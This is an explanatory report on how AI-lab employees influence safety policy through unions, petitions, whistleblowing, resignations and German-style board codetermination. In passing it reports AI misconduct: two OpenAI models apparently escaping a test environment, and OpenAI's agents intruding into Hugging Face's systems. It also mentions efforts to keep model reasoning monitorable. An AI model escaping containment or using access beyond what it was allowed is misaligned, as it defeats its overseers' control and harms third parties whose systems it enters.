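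Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, and Turner credits the company for this. He also points out that such a review has little information to assess under an "any lawful use" contract, since Google will not know what the Pentagon does with the model.

Anthropic's researchers were in a different position because their management initially agreed with them. Curi reports that they complicated the company's later attempt to reach a settlement with the Pentagon. Staff can more easily hold a company to a promise if management has already publicly defended it, because backing down would then damage the company's reputation as well as drive away some employees.

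### A union at Google DeepMind

The defeat in April strengthened an attempt to turn occasional protest into a standing right. In May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would give a leading AI laboratory its first union. The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the old weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also asked for each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

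The CWU announced that 98% had voted in favour of unionising, but it balloted only its own members at DeepMind. The result therefore doesn't show what the roughly 1,000 employees covered by the bid thought.

Talks over voluntary recognition went badly. A CWU officer complained that management had left them to its personnel department as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents and acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a recognition ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The vote had not yet taken place at the start of December. Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to unions, said it would cover 1,200 employees.

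A new law has also made recruiting easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces. Google then agreed in November to let Prospect, a third union, sign up staff at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over military contracts or safety policy. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law gives this argument some support, because the compulsory procedure has traditionally covered pay, hours and holidays, and anything further needs the employer's agreement. Of the staff's demands, the individual right to refuse a project is probably the closest to an ordinary employment term. That right would let people withdraw their work without losing their jobs, which makes acting less risky and could raise S. But Google could still give the work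 to someone else.

A union could help most by letting staff act together. It can ballot everyone in secret and call a joint strike, so nobody has to resign alone in the hope that others will follow. Supporters have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini, although Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who took part in the campaign, told Steinhorn that she was not saying a strike was close. One researcher told Fortune in May that unionising might win staff a place in ethics reviews or on the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, though the recognition procedure doesn't require Google to offer either.

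### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

OpenAI's staff had more success against the company's president, Greg Brockman. In 2025, he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can spend without limit on elections) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, while Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity.

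*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post on the company's political position. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after publication, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Brockman's second $25 million donation had not arrived as of 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

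Brockman's stated reason was that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". That distraction is S in the inequality, the loss from staff arguing instead of working. G was small for OpenAI because the donation was Brockman's own money and the company could disown the group without losing any business.

Other explanations are possible. The second payment was due in the first quarter, so Brockman was already late when he wrote to staff and may have been having doubts. In May he had said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC for which OpenAI employees planned to pool more than $200,000, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Still, Brockman announced the decision only to his staff and explained it by its effect on them. The employees' influence is easier to see here than in the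 other 2026 cases.

Employees had stopped a donation to Leading the Future, but the effect on politics was modest because the group had plenty of money without it. It took $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its network still had $34 million in cash late in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

OpenAI's researchers also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions ultimately follow what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said, less flatteringly, that executives came to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. These three accounts could all be true. OpenAI's tolerance also has limits, and in October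 it fired three employees over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

### How long the gains last

The weapons pledge that Google's employees won in June 2018 lasted more than six and a half years. That is a fairly long time for a voluntary promise in a fast-moving industry, but Google dropped the pledge just before the military market for AI became valuable. Some of the pledge's effects outlasted it, including the Pentagon's doubts about Google in 2026.

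Gains like this tend to wear away because the inequality has to hold again each time management reconsiders. Suppose management reviews a promise once a year, and staff have a 90% chance each time of mustering enough pressure to defend it. The chance that the promise survives seven reviews is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Management needs to win only once, and it can wait until the organisers have left or a rival has moved first. It can also sign a contract without telling anyone.

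A staff consent rule would remove this weakness while in force, because the old policy would stay in place by default even if staff were tired, distracted or badly informed.

Timing makes the problem worse for a safety policy. Maven became a scandal because employees could picture a drone strike, but a company may loosen a safety policy by changing a few words in a long technical document and publishing it on the day it takes effect. By the time staff have understood the change and discussed it, they are trying to reverse a decision already made, and G now includes the embarrassment of retreating.

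### If AI does more of the research

Automation could directly reduce the left side of the inequality. If an AI system can do the work an employee refuses to do, S falls towards zero, and so does that employee's share of D. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that smaller workforces had already made it harder to organize the kind of resistance that ended Google's Maven contract.

Anthropic's announcement in November that AI had doubled its pace of progress is a limited guide to staff leverage. The figure measures how much slower the company would be without AI, while leverage depends on how much slower it would be without its staff. Losing either could cripple a laboratory. Automation can increase the leverage of the employees it has not yet replaced. If AI doubles the pace but researchers still have to choose the problems and check the results, a month-long strike sets the company back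 by two months of progress at the old speed.

In late 2026 the companies still behaved as if they badly needed those people. Curi wrote in October that the best researchers were in extraordinarily short supply, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries a great deal about attrition. They also say the technology changes so fast that a replacement's training may be out of date before it is finished. These sources are organising a union, which gives them a strong reason to stress how hard they are to replace, but the pay on offer supports their claim.

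Employees' leverage will probably shrink, starting with engineers whose tasks AI can take over, while a small group who direct the research may gain some for a time. Mass petitions would then be weaker, and more would depend on the views of perhaps a few dozen people, whom management can consult, promote or pay individually. If every employee had an equal vote, the weight of that vote would not depend on how easily the company could replace them.

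Companies may have to honour their most important commitments when their researchers are already much easier to replace. A company that crosses its threshold for automated AI research will, almost by definition, need its researchers less than before. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the time to unionise is now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

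## Public warnings and resignations

Employees can put pressure on management directly, through a petition or a refusal to work, or take a complaint outside the company, often by resigning and then speaking publicly. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He used "exit" for unhappy people leaving an organisation and "voice" for their complaining and trying to change it.

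Hirschman began with Nigeria's state railway, whose service stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest, and public money protected it from the lost revenue. Complaints can therefore lose force when people leave, but the possibility of leaving can strengthen them, because managers listen more closely to people who might leave.

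Hirschman also noticed that some people are still affected by an organization after they leave it. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town that depends on its public schools, and a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in a world that the company's models affect. Hirschman thought that for people in this position, leaving means resigning in protest and continuing the fight from outside.

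A public warning informs people who can put pressure on the company in ways the employee cannot. Legislators can pass laws, customers can cancel and job candidates can go elsewhere, but they know little about what happens inside the company. A researcher whose departure would barely affect the leverage inequality can therefore still have a lot of influence. A warning works only if outsiders believe it and are willing to act on it. The company can also penalize employees who speak out.

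### The right-to-warn letter

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit paperwork required departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

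OpenAI backed down within days. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides.

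This may be the clearest concession anyone has won by speaking out about a leading AI company. The complaint concerned a specific document that OpenAI could not easily defend, and the company gave up little by dropping it.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four of whom still worked there, signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, the only person to sign by name while working at one of the companies. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

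The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have few obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap if confidentiality agreements didn't stop them. Ordinary whistleblower protection would not help much because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

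1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
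4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new board safety committee. It had already conceded most of the first request in May, and the Raising Concerns Policy it published that autumn addressed part of the second. It did not accept the fourth request, which is the hardest for any company to accept because it would let employees decide when the internal channels had failed.

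Among other companies, Anthropic has renounced contracts of this kind, while DeepMind was still only looking to amend its lifetime ban in late 2026.

### What the law now protects

California turned parts of the letter into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not stop or punish them for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

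Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and brief officers and directors every quarter. This covers much of the second request, but not reports to an independent expert organisation. The act also does not protect people who go to the press, so it leaves out the fourth request and the public part of the third. Its definition of a protected employee excludes most of the workforce, although California's general whistleblower law covers anyone who reports illegal conduct to the authorities.

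European law goes further on public disclosure. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive protects contractors and former workers as well as current staff. People may go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted within a set period, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the letter's fourth request, but it applies only to breaches of the law. The directive may also do little for researchers in San Francisco or DeepMind's staff in London, because it works through the national laws of EU members.

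Congress has considered similar protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related dangers to public safety, even if no law has been broken. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte later proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as essentially a federal version of California's and New York's rules on what developers must publish and report. Neither bill appears to have become law by the start of December 2026.

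These rules all protect people who disclose something, but none lets them block a decision. That limit matters most when a company changes its safety policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published policy, so a risk researcher who sees the company break it can safely tell the attorney general. But the company can first rewrite the policy so that the conduct that worried the researcher is no longer a breach. It must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The researcher would still have some protection if they could show reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe, but the new policy would remain in force.

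### The departures of 2024

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that was meant to work out how to control superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike accused the company of putting its products ahead of safety. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do.

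OpenAI broke up Leike's team, and he joined Anthropic. Eleven days after his public criticism, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, which has since gained the power to halt a release. His warning may have helped prompt the committee's creation, though OpenAI was also about to train a new model and was dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements.

Kokotajlo similarly said that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing" to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual work. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* quoted him alongside Leike. In August 2024, he told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff had left. He thought many had given up, one by one.

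Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. If he was right, its safety researchers lost influence while also losing colleagues, much as Hirschman's theory would predict. Kokotajlo became better known after he left, for co-writing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

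### Jacob Coxon and the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter was closer to a plea from inside the industry for someone to restrain all the companies at once than to a revolt against management.

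After three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. He said they were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, and that some of the people building it thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

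Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His warning was a prediction about incentives, and he did not allege a breach of Anthropic's safety policy or object to a particular change in it.

He also told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. It would have vested around early November, shortly before the company's stock market listing. Giving it up was good evidence that he was sincere, since people rarely give up a fortune for publicity, but it doesn't show that he was right. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and any company with thousands of employees will have a few who are far more fearful than average.

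Colleagues' support was better evidence on that point. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly responded that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, backed Coxon's account.

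Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". He had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and was about to join METR, the outside evaluator. In his own essay, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and he attributes Anthropic's better record on incidents partly to luck.

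Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job, which suggests that senior safety staff at Anthropic can say alarming things in public without resigning.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the audiences for public warnings. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's nearly identical complaint in 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" when he quit Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, but only about 1 million people saw it in two days. Within 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international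 treaty.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. By September most Americans opposed rapid construction of data centres, and politicians had begun to respond. He also points out that repetition can spread a belief whether or not it is true, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Sharma. This is discouraging for an employee who wants to stop a policy change, because the resignation that would matter most may come when the public is paying little attention. Sharma left in the same month that Anthropic gave up its central promise to wait for safeguards.

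Some critics thought Coxon had made poor use of his audience. Fortune (2026) complained that he addressed his main call to action to other researchers, which left the public with little to do. Calcalist notes that he did mention one measure, a possible "temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but as something a race might eventually make necessary.

After Coxon's warning, Amodei published a plan on 12 September for slowing development at the frontier, and Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. Later that month the heads of the leading companies met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge to add safety measures. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) lists the pledge among the events that followed the warning. Coxon probably hastened some of this, but the summer's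 security incidents and the July letter had already put pressure on the companies, so it is hard to say what his resignation added.

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches and, after three and a half years, was among its longest-serving employees. In an essay for The Atlantic, published in early October, he argued that the company finds problems by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as its models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him calling the culture broken. As evidence, he cited the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

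Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Shortly before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had failed its safety tests.

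Robinson thought the debate had to go beyond specific rules and laws to the way people in these companies work. His complaint is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect safety through rules about amending policies, because a veto could keep a promise in the safety policy but could not make a hurried company careful in carrying it out.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it. The third, Jasmine Wang, had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

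OpenAI said the three safety team members it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. OpenAI did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

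A week later the three researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms as they then stood. Their accounts of the individual cases differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent.
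- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans, so that people can monitor it. The letter says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material and believed that senior leaders supported the work.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.

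Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to guard confidential information, especially during a security investigation, and an employer may withhold evidence for legal reasons or to protect others. The researchers' accounts are detailed and mostly easy for OpenAI to check, which counts somewhat in their favour, but they come from people defending their reputations. Both versions could be partly true if OpenAI began strictly enforcing some rules that its staff had long treated as flexible.

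Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. The claimed chilling effect could occur even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the firings, because employees who do not know those reasons may be afraid to speak up. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining what the three did or by writing clearer rules, and the letter asks for such rules.

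Little direct evidence exists on how many people have stopped speaking out. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports the three researchers' claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety. The company disputes this claim. Robinson's resignation became public two days after the dismissals, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between them.

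The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to limit METR's access. In November, however, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements address part of the letter's first recommendation. The other recommendations were to preserve the ability to monitor models and to keep an open culture.

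The case also shows a gap in SB 53, which protects reports to regulators and superiors. METR is neither, so a safety researcher who shares too much with an outside evaluator like it may have no protection under the act, even if the evaluator is the outsider best able to understand the problem.

### Whether cautious staff should leave

A resignation can inform the public, but it also takes a cautious person out of the company. Someone who has left can no longer see the unredacted risk reports, object in a meeting or refuse a task. Under a staff consent rule, the cautious side would lose a vote as well. The person also can no longer influence the company by threatening to resign.

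On 8 October, Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning who trained some of the researchers he was addressing, made the case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's belief that it must reach self-improving AI first because no one else will use it morally.

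He also warns readers about their own reasoning, writing that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. Hirschman saw the same danger in American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. The worse things became, the more necessary they could feel, so almost no failure could persuade them to resign.

Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. People who leave could work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. This option makes his advice more practical, but it also means he is recruiting for his own organisation.

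The writer Scott Alexander (2026) answered this kind of argument three weeks later in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should stop and their safety-minded employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best. If the world fails to agree on one, he thinks the best remaining hope is for careful companies to be ahead, so that they could stop just short of superintelligence and spend their lead on safety research, using very advanced AI to help. That plan needs good safety teams inside the leading companies, and a wave of resignations would weaken them.

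A commenter in the forum thread *Do you work at an AI lab?* argues that someone who quits will probably be replaced by a person who is almost as good at the work but cares less about the danger, so it would be better to stay until many colleagues are ready to demand a pause together. The argument is reasonable, but being easy to replace also somewhat weakens the case for staying, because the company then has little reason to listen to that employee when the time comes. Someone who is hard to replace could achieve more by staying, but would also slow the company more by leaving.

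Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's point that a pause may fail and that somebody should prepare for this. But he expects a few more resignations to help on balance even if the race continues, though he is unsure, and he thinks that quitting while raising the alarm plainly works. Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that in practice it amounts to the ordinary case for racing, that the good side must build dangerous technology before the bad side does.

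Whether an employee should resign or stay probably depends on the person. Someone who improves models' capabilities contributes to the AI race by staying, so the case for leaving is stronger for them than for someone who tests safeguards. It also matters how much employees can say without resigning. Hubinger could confirm Coxon's warning from inside Anthropic, and his word carried weight because he still worked there. Coxon's resignation drew public attention, so each made the other more effective. If OpenAI's researchers now have to fear for their jobs when they speak to outsiders, as their fired colleagues claim, staying there does less good.

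Alexander's plan also assumes that the leading company will stop when the moment comes. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay when it has a clear lead gives this assumption some support, but the board can amend the promise without asking the staff. Employees who stayed for that moment could object, threaten to leave or warn the public, but by then AI may already be able to do much of their work. The case for staying would be stronger if they could also vote on changes to the promise.

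## How German law gives workers seats on company boards

Employees of large German companies already vote, through elected representatives, on some of their employers' most important decisions. They have a legal right, called codetermination, to take part in running the company through seats on its board and through works councils, which the staff of a workplace elect.

German stock corporations must have two boards. The management board runs the company, while the supervisory board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the managers. (A company with the European legal form, the SE, may choose a single board, but most German SEs have two, according to Redenius-Hövermann, Strenger and Bernhardt.) Under the Stock Corporation Act, nobody may normally sit on both boards, and the supervisory board may not take over the managers' work. Workers get seats only on the supervisory board, so at a German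 AI company they could question the managers who wrote the safety policy but could not write it themselves.

### Three laws

The strongest form of codetermination came first. In 1948 the Allies gave workers half the board seats in large coal, iron and steel companies, to break the power of the industrialists who had financed the Nazis. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, describes how German unions then tried to win the same share across the whole economy. In 1952 they got only a third of the seats in other industries. In 1976 the governing Social Democrats raised the share to half in the largest companies, but their business-friendly coalition partner secured a tie-breaking vote for shareholders.

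Three statutes now apply: the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951), for coal and steel; the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976); and the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004), which kept the 1952 rules with minor changes. The Federal Ministry of Justice provides translations of all three.

| Law | Companies covered | Worker side's seats | Who decides if the two sides disagree |
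|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | More than 500 employees | One third | The shareholder side, by majority |
| 1976 | More than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair, whom the shareholder side can choose |
| 1951 | Coal and steel, more than 1,000 employees | 5 of 11 | A neutral eleventh member |

Under the 2004 Act, employees elect their board representatives in a direct secret ballot. These representatives hold a third of the seats, which lets them voice workers' views, but the other members can easily outvote them. Two American bills proposed roughly the same share in 2018.

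The 1976 Act sets the size of the board by the size of the workforce. Each side has six seats in companies with up to 10,000 employees, eight in those with up to 20,000, and ten in larger ones. On the largest boards, the ten worker members are seven employees of the company and three trade union representatives. One of the seven must belong to the executive staff, a category of senior employees who choose the candidates for that seat. Unions nominate candidates for their three seats, but the workforce elects them. Employees normally vote directly in companies with up to 8,000 employees and through elected delegates in larger ones.

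At an AI company, the union representatives might know little about AI, and the executive might agree with management. Employees can stand for a seat only after a year at the company, so Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, could not have stood. If a company doubled its workforce every year, at least half of its staff would be too new to stand.

Coal and steel companies have a more balanced arrangement. Each side has four representatives and one further member, who must not work for the company, a union or an employers' association, or have a significant economic interest in the company. These ten members propose an eleventh, who must meet the same conditions, by a majority vote that includes at least three votes from each side. If they fail, a conciliation committee with two members from each side suggests candidates, and shareholders can choose alone only if that also fails.

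Even this arrangement does not give workers a full veto, since the neutral member may side with the shareholders and outvote them 6 to 5. But neither side can count on the neutral member's vote. The 1951 Act does give the worker side one real veto, as a majority of its members can block the appointment or dismissal of the labour director, who sits on the management board.

### A disputed vote on a board of twenty

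Suppose a large AI developer were a German company under the 1976 Act, with ten shareholder members and ten worker members on its supervisory board. Management wants to loosen the safety policy and needs the board's consent. All ten worker members object.

1. The board will already have elected a chair, which takes two thirds of its seats, or 14 votes. If nobody gets 14, the shareholder members elect the chair by themselves and the worker members elect the vice-chair. The shareholder side can therefore always have its own chair if it insists.
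2. The board votes on the change and splits 10 to 10. A measure needs a majority of the votes cast, so for the moment it fails.
3. The board votes again on the same question, with the same result.
4. The chair now gets a second vote, known as the casting vote, and the change passes by 11 to 10. The vice-chair has no such vote.

The worker members could not stop this by walking out. The board can decide when half its members take part, and the ten shareholder members are exactly half. Absent members can vote in writing, and the chair can cast the second vote that way too.

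With half the seats, the workers are therefore one vote short of blocking the change, so they are not a veto player. If one shareholder member votes with them, the change fails by 11 to 9, and if one abstains, it fails by 10 to 9.

How much the worker seats limit management depends on whether the shareholder members vote independently. On the scale from 0 to 100 used earlier, suppose the safety policy scores 70 and management wants 40. The ten shareholder members have ideals of 51, 53, 55 and so on up to 69. If they were the whole board, management would need six votes, so it would have to satisfy the sixth least cautious member, whose ideal is 61, and could lower the policy to 52. If ten worker members who reject any loosening join the board, management needs all ten shareholder members, including the one at 69, and can lower the policy only to 68. But if the shareholder members agree to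 vote as a bloc regardless of their own views, the worker seats don't affect the outcome.

Worker members can also delay a change of managers but not prevent it. On the first ballot, appointing or dismissing a member of the management board requires the votes of two thirds of the supervisory board's members. If that ballot fails, a committee of four, normally two from each side, has a month to make a proposal. The second ballot then requires only a simple majority of the members. If it also fails, the chair can use a casting vote in the third.

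### The ruling of 1979

Companies and employers' associations challenged the 1976 Act before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that it in effect gave workers equal or greater power. On 1 March 1979 the court upheld the Act, largely because of the casting vote.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 1979) defined parity as a relationship in which neither side can force through a decision without the consent of at least part of the other. In Tsebelis's terms, each side would be a veto player. The court found that the Act stopped short of parity because the shareholder side could choose the chair and use the second vote in a conflict, an advantage the court called slight.

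The companies replied that the casting vote was worthless in practice, because using it would damage relations with the workforce and shareholders would feel forced to compromise. The court answered that every form of codetermination carries this risk whenever shareholders outvote workers. Shareholders who choose not to use their advantage still have it. The court added that even friendly negotiations are unequal, since the workers need an agreement more than the shareholders do. Talks over a safety policy would be unequal in the same way. Worker members might win a concession from a chair who wanted to avoid a public fight, but they would know that the chair could end the talks at any time.

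Another objection was that the workers' representatives would vote as a bloc while the shareholders' representatives split. The court thought the workers' side was more likely to split, because ordinary employees, executives and union officials have different interests, while the rules for electing the shareholders' side leave minority shareholders without representatives.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open whether other forms of codetermination would be constitutional, so its ruling does not settle whether parliament could give workers at every large company a veto over major decisions. The metalworkers' union IG Metall wants to abolish the chair's double vote because, it says, shareholders have used it too often in recent years to outvote workers.

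### Volkswagen's two-thirds rule

Volkswagen workers have a stronger position on one kind of decision because of a special law that Parliament passed in 1960, when it turned the company into a stock corporation and sold most of the shares to the public. *Das VW-Gesetz* (Schmid and Buhr, 2008) traces the law to a dispute over who owned the company. The Nazis had built its factory with money seized from the trade unions, which claimed the company after the war. Berthold Huber, who led IG Metall at the time of the article, described the law as what the unions received for giving up that claim.

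Section 4(2) of the law allows Volkswagen to build or move a production site only if two thirds of the supervisory board's members consent, which means 14 on a board of 20. The ten shareholder members therefore need support from at least four worker members. Even if the chair could vote twice, the shareholder side would have only 11 votes. Seven opponents can block a plan, so the ten worker members can stop it even if three of them support it. Because the threshold is two thirds of all members, not of votes cast, staying away has the same effect as voting no.

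Huber told a rally in 2008 that no plant could move without the workers' consent, and praised the law for protecting jobs. The European Court of Justice had ruled against other parts of the law the year before, including a cap on any one shareholder's votes. The Niedersächsische Staatskanzlei, the office of Lower Saxony's state premier, does not list the rule on plants among the contested provisions in its account of the judgment.

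Volkswagen's workers have the same share of board seats as workers at other companies of its size, but they can veto new plants because that decision needs a larger majority. A group can block a measure alone if the remaining members are too few to pass it. Under a two-thirds rule, the group needs more than a third of the seats. On a board of nine with three worker members, the other six are exactly two thirds and could still pass the measure.

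### How a safety policy could come before the board

Section 111(4) of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires a company's articles, or the supervisory board itself, to list certain types of transaction for which managers need the board's consent. The board may not delegate the drafting of its list to a committee.

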